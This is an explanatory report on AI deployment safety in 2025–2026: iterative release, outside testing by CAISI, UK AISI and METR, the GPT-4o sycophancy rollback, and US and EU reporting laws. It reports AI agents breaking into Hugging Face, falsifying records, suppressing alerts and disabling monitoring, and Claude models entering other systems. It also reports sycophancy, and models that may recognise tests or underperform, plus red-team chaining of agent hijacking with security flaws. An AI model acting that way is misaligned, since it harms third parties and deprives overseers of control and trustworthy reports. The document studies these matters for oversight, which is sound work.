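The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, had early access to ChatGPT agent and later tested the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown security flaws that CAISI found. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

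CAISI's testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But they then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the sequence worked about half the time. They also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The UK AI Security Institute had been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May, two months before the launch, and continued until GPT-5 came out in August. OpenAI let the institute's testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing ways to get dangerous material in or out without triggering the filters. By the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to get past the safeguards, and they set off many warnings while developing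 those techniques.

OpenAI concluded that continuing work with outside testers can be more valuable than a single round of tests before release. The CAISI result supports this, since the launch review seems to have missed the flaws. But it doesn't show that developers need public use to find such flaws. Professionals found these with OpenAI's permission, and a few more weeks of testing the finished product before launch might have been enough to find them.

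### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment for years. It opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and wrote about two years later that real use had given it knowledge about misuse that it "couldn't have gained" otherwise. Its fullest defence is *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025.

OpenAI writes there that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, to arrive in one sudden jump. A developer who expects a jump can learn little from today's systems except how to practise caution. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the developer can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

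Tests can't cover everything people will do with an agent, as users showed when they planned holidays and recovered photos with Claude Code. OpenAI repeated the point in July 2026, after pausing staff access to its long-running model: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". If some faults will appear only in use, it is better to find them while the agent is still weak. A developer can learn about misunderstood instructions from an agent that orders the wrong groceries, with far less harm than if the agent were running a company's payroll.

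Gradual release also gives other people time to adapt. A bank that sees customers' agents logging in can redesign its security checks before agents become good enough to empty accounts. If a developer kept five generations of agents to itself and then released the sixth, the bank would face all the changes at once.

A simple model shows what this approach needs in order to work. Suppose a developer notices each harmful incident with probability *d*. On average, 1 ÷ *d* incidents will then happen up to and including the first one it notices. More will happen while it prepares a fix or withdraws the product. The total harm is roughly

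(1 ÷ *d* + *r* × *t*) × *h*

where *r* is the number of incidents per day, *t* is the number of days until the fix, and *h* is the harm done by each incident. If the developer notices one incident in ten, *r* is 5 and *t* is 4, about 30 incidents will occur before the problem ends.

OpenAI's conditions for iterative deployment correspond to these terms. Monitoring raises *d*, limited access lowers *r*, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model shortens *t*. ChatGPT agent partly met these conditions. It ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor and change it, and each subscriber had a message limit. But OpenAI planned to open it to all Pro, Plus and Team subscribers within days, which left little time to learn from a small group.

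None of the three conditions reduces *h*. When one incident could kill many people, a developer shouldn't wait for the first one. OpenAI accepts that it may have to limit some future models to trusted users, as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing, or release only the technologies a model produces.

### What the critics object to

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that no other industry could do this, and that gradual releases may expose people to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. The Decoder similarly wrote of ChatGPT agent that, with hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, there would almost certainly be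 victims. Only subscribers, a much smaller group, could use the agent at launch, but even a small failure rate would have affected some of them.

Altman's warning partly answers the objection about consent, because a subscriber who read it could decide whether to take the risk. But the agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. Someone who emails a friend about an illness has not agreed to let the friend's agent read the message, and has no way of knowing that a malicious web page might trick the agent into passing it on. Stronger limits on what the agent may read would help the sender, but a longer warning to users would not.

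Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the company's March 2025 post but disputed its account of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to a belief that AI would advance in sudden jumps. Brundage, who had helped plan the release, said the caution had nothing to do with such a belief and that the release was an early example of iterative deployment. He feared that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that staff would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could delay a product.

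OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent four months later is evidence against that fear, at least for biology, because the company added safeguards without such evidence. But it added them to release the agent, so we can't tell from this case what evidence would have persuaded managers to delay the release.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that releasing in stages works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports him. Claude Opus 4.6 could almost never turn a browser flaw into a working attack, but its successor did so routinely, so even years of watching people use the older model would not have prepared anyone for the change.

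Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry, called the post "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation. Testing in isolation would prevent some harm, but it can't reproduce what millions of users will ask for. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an isolated test can fail too.

Some harms also can't be undone. A company can withdraw an agent that leaks medical records, but people who saw the records will still know what they contain. If the company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies and can remove the safeguards. In the mathematical model above, *t* then has no limit. OpenAI itself writes that before sharing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious group might modify them. Learning from use can still help with the next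 model, but not with the copies people already have.

### How long testers get

Critics also argue that competition encourages companies to let users find what testers had no time to look for. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be "more cautious, not less".

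The Financial Times had two further criticisms. OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous abilities by giving models extra training on specialised data, but had done this only with older, less capable models. It had also run some tests on intermediate versions instead of the final model.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. According to Goldbach (2025), who reposted the article, OpenAI also said there was no agreed method for the extra training and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI maintained that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones.

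The reply about automation is partly convincing. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. OpenAI later reported more than 5,000 hours of outside and internal work on its biological safeguards over three testing campaigns. But automation can't shorten a test that observes an agent working for three days, or a laboratory trial with human volunteers. Two SecureBio virologists did about ten hours of red-teaming on ChatGPT agent, which is enough to find obvious dangers but not to rule out others.

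The same complaint had spread beyond OpenAI by July 2026. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks with a new model. Several testers often had to share one connection and soon reached its usage limit. Other testers, such as METR with Claude Opus 5.5 and SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra, still had two or three weeks. The article includes no reply from the companies about testing time.

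More time would not remove every obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the model-testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder security benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. Testers therefore have to "stay on their good side", which makes it harder to demand more time or publish an unwelcome result.

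### The GPT-4o update as a test of the argument

Three months before it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o is a chat model, not an agent, but OpenAI published an unusually full account of what its staff knew before the update's launch and learned afterwards.

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

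OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies as an extra reward in training. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, so this probably taught the model to agree more. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

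The model generally did well on the fixed tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers chose to rely on the measurements over the experts' impressions, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

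| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Defenders of iterative deployment can point out that within three days ordinary use exposed a fault the tests had missed, and that OpenAI was able to reverse it because the model ran on the company's own servers.

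The rest of the case favours the critics. OpenAI did start with limited access, in the form of the A/B test, but the results wrongly favoured release. Users' approval had helped cause the fault in training, and their approval in the test then persuaded managers to release the update despite the experts' doubts. The fault became clear only after many more people had the update and complained. Learning from users therefore depends on which of their reactions a company measures, because people may rate a flattering answer highly and regret acting on it a week later.

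Three days was also long enough for the update to affect many people. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a seriously harmful decision, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody has published the real number, and restoring the old model didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

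Users could take longer to notice an agent's faults than a chatbot's. They can see when a chatbot calls a foolish plan brilliant, but if an agent sends private files to a stranger or invents a telephone number on a form, they may see only that the task is finished. User complaints are therefore a weaker substitute for monitoring with agents than with chatbots.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned, in some cases, to offer early versions to volunteers. This partly answers the objection about consent, because volunteers know they are testing something. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI could have made the most important one, taking its own testers more seriously, without releasing the update.

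### Resignations and the debate over internal models

By late 2026 some of the strongest criticism came from people who built the models, and it went beyond public release. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

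Coxon's warning challenges the assumption behind iterative deployment. OpenAI expects each system to be similar enough to the last that lessons from the earlier one still apply. An AI that improved itself quickly might change too much for those lessons to apply before anyone outside the company had used it. Coxon's resignation is evidence of what an insider believes, but it can't establish that this will happen. Still, Hubinger's agreement makes it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee.

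David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described a wider disagreement inside both companies. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made available safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous and the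 article doesn't describe the tests in detail, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

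Anthropic is right about internal models, as its own trouble with early versions of Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in had shown. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but it doesn't protect the developer's own systems or any outside system the model can reach.

It would also give up much of what iterative deployment is supposed to provide. Independent researchers would have less chance to find faults, and banks, schools and governments would have less warning of what was coming. Mills describes a compromise in which the developer keeps its most capable models internal and sells products built with them for science, mathematics and business. OpenAI had mentioned a similar possibility in March 2025. Outsiders would get some of the benefits but have to rely on the developer's account of the model behind the product.

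### What the two sides agree on

Critics and defenders disagree less about method than their language suggests. OpenAI accepts that testing before release is essential and that some models may be too dangerous for general use. Brundage defended the gradual release of GPT-2, and Trager complained that OpenAI's post had left out staged deployment, in which a small group tries a system before a larger group does. Neither asked developers to predict everything in advance.

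They disagree about who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI has acted on suspicion alone in biology, and later in cybersecurity with Astra, but Brundage worried that staff with other kinds of doubts would have to prove them before the company would act. The GPT-4o testers were in that position. A company could settle this in advance by writing down which objections will stop a launch and who can overrule them.

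They also disagree about how far lessons from one system apply to the next. This is partly a factual question that forecasts like those OpenAI made for GPT-5.4 can help answer. If a developer's forecasts keep failing when abilities jump, the developer has good reason to make its next release smaller.

The dispute about consent is harder to settle with evidence because it concerns who may impose a risk on whom. A low rate of harm matters to someone deciding whether to use an agent, but it does not give that person the right to accept the risk for everyone whose emails are in their inbox.

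Axios quotes Hobbhahn of Apollo Research as saying that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, both sides are arguing about too late a stage. Outside testers would need access while a company is still training its models, even though that is when they have the least power to demand it and the company has the most to keep secret.

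## Outside checks: METR's review of Anthropic and the legal duties to test and report

In 2026, METR examined unreleased models and company records that outsiders had rarely seen. The companies gave this access voluntarily and set many of the terms. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to assess their most capable models and report some of what they find.

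### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. These included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low".

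Anthropic built its case from several claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
- The faults Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned only in some situations, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
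- If a model is misaligned everywhere, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A model may catch mistakes in an argument about its own safety, but its approval is not independent evidence.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

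METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. A rough formula shows why the reason matters:

chance of catastrophe = *m* × *c* × *f*

Here *m* is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, *c* is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *m* is 10%, *c* is 1% and *f* is 50%. Their product is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If a more capable model raises only *c*, to 50%, the product rises to 2.5%, or 1 in 40. A conclusion that the risk is low because a model's abilities are weak can therefore quickly go out of date as models improve.

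METR also called the 186-page report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. That second doubt limits how much anyone can learn from a finding of low risk. Suppose an assessment would find low risk 90% of the time when the risk really is low, and 60% of the time when it is high. A finding of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the risk was low should become only about 86% sure.

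Anthropic had listed some of the same weaknesses. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, might have stronger covert abilities, and might change suddenly in both abilities and tendencies as they grow. Anthropic had already learned from Mythos Preview that a review can miss behaviour that appears only in long sessions.

METR's access mattered most for judging the monitoring. METR saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused reading of the report, also notes that some monitoring weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version. Anthropic has good reason to withhold such examples, because they could teach someone how to avoid the monitors, but readers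 of the public version would have overestimated Anthropic's safeguards.

Five days before METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it would give METR much broader access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff would be able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. They also got company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review before this arrangement and did not benefit from it.

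### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of the research itself.

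METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 went on sale, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic was therefore right about the model but had not shown it. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in response to the review.

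Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, including a private version of the August report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research, the point at which the company is supposed to start preparing for greater danger. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. When a company sets and revises its own thresholds, someone else needs to check at least whether its models have reached them.

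Readers can't check METR's judgement very well either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

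### The Frontier Risk Report

These reviews all concerned one company, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered four: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models at the time, with their raw reasoning visible, and supplied unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without anyone's permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

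METR organised the evidence around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It expected harmful operations by agents to become harder to stop within months. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR had not predicted that attack, but it had correctly warned of danger inside the companies.

The four companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. That may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but it leaves customers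 and regulators unable to tell which one manages its agents best.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues for repeating such company-wide assessments at regular intervals instead of checking each model once, at release. The case for this is strong, because a check at release comes too late for a model that staff have used for months, and a model like Model 2 never gets one.

### What an outsider needs to see

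To check a claim that an agent can't do something, a tester needs the final model or a close copy, a helpful-only version, permission to retrain it, and enough time and computing power for long tasks. A tester who can read the model's reasoning is more likely to notice cheating or deliberate underperformance.

Even with all this, the tester may run out of hard enough tasks, as METR did with Mythos 5. METR then drew some reassurance from a small amount of extra information Anthropic shared. Outsiders therefore also need the developer's own results and a chance to question its staff.

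To check claims about safeguards and propensities, an outside tester needs a different kind of access. The tester has to choose which records of training and internal use to read, and attack the monitors to see what gets past them. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, discovered the falsified records only after OpenAI gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms varied:

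| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Best internal model, its raw reasoning, unpublished information | No veto; could redact its own information or withdraw |
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | The model for 10 business days with visible reasoning, benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit |
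| Review of misalignment claims, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of AI research, November | The private Risk Report and extensive unpublished data | Redacted most of the best evidence |
| Staff working inside Anthropic, from October | Nearly the same systems as Anthropic's risk team | No veto over risk analysis |

Giving METR more access did not always mean that the public learned more. METR had the least access for its October review of the misalignment claims, which it published without redactions. It had far more access for its November assessment but could publish only part of the evidence.

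### What the law requires

The companies in these examples could have refused outside scrutiny, but laws apply whether or not a developer wants it. The three main laws have different requirements.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
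| Testing | Evaluations that meet the state of the art | The developer publishes its own approach and must follow it | The developer publishes its own approach and must follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

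The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that it does.

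The code's testing requirements are stricter than those of either American law. It covers propensities as well as capabilities, and it requires elicitation good enough to match what a realistic attacker could achieve. A developer that stopped its tests at a few million tokens, when attackers could use 50 million, would have trouble meeting that standard. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Most of the results go to the EU's AI Office instead of the public.

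The EU rules are weaker on internal use. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model it never meant to sell falls outside the rules.

SB 53 directly covers internal use of models. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and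 state how much outsiders were involved in them. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

However, SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get past monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody might not meet any of the definitions, even if it revealed a lot about how agents behave.

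New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Companies don't have to comply until January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the office will use its powers.

### The White House Accord

In the US, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

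The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards exist. This makes it easier for a company to hire a firm that checks only whether staff followed procedures. METR's experience suggests that the contracts will matter more than the deadline, especially whether they let auditors read internal records and publish unwelcome findings. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

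### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of making deceptive promises about safety. He argues that these practices endanger the public and make OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the community's rights. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices.

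Much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a similar summary of the company's defence.

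OpenAI's reply may also help the state, because if the whole industry knew that agents could misbehave in this way, a careful developer would have prepared for it. The defence is stronger if other developers discovered the problem only afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly supports that version. It describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during security tests. One occurred in January 2026, but Anthropic disclosed none of them until 30 July, after the Hugging Face attack.

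The answer also depends on how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored, but it was much easier to predict that agents trained to hack might attack a real target if their safeguards were off and they had a way onto the internet. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier, which favours the state if it only has to show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI can answer that those staff did not understand what they had seen, and that the people who restarted the tests may not have known about it.

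In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes when they actually knew it was hazardous. Bonta appears to be preparing to make a similar argument, since he accuses OpenAI of acting knowingly. But OpenAI's agents were running in a test, and nobody was promoting them to the public, so the court may not consider the two cases closely comparable.

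### Whether the duties produce knowledge

A duty to report can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and found three break-ins. While gathering records to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed. They found a fourth break-in in that set before METR had analysed anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found no other case as serious.

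The August Risk Report also disclosed a safeguard failure. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's software for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The article's title gives the number of affected conversations as 133 million. Testing the model would not have revealed this failure, because the fault lay in how the company used the safeguard.

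Both discoveries came from checking actual records. A duty to describe a policy is less likely to lead to such discoveries, because a company can describe its policy without looking at anything new. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, criticized Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 on these grounds, saying it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

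Amodei has a point about flexibility. Anthropic's best tests of research ability became too easy for models within months, and a law that had named those tests would now require companies to run useless tests. But a law can leave the choice of test open and still require a company to search its training records, let outsiders attack its monitors or tell the state when an agent leaves its sandbox. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so that penalty barely constrains a company whose framework makes few commitments.

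Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and the public could judge whether an evaluator did a good job.

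Her last argument applies to METR too. Readers can disagree with METR's interpretation in its report on Hugging Face, but they have to trust METR on most of the important evidence in its November assessment of Anthropic. An AI office or a court could see more of the evidence than the public does without giving trade secrets to competitors, so regulators have good reason to employ people who can understand it.

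The lawsuit could make companies less willing to look for faults in their agents. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A company's lawyers may conclude that an unrecorded fault carries less legal risk than one described in a public report. Courts can reduce the incentive not to look by considering what a careful developer would have found, as well as what the company knew. SB 53 also reduces it by exempting incident reports to the state from public-records requests.
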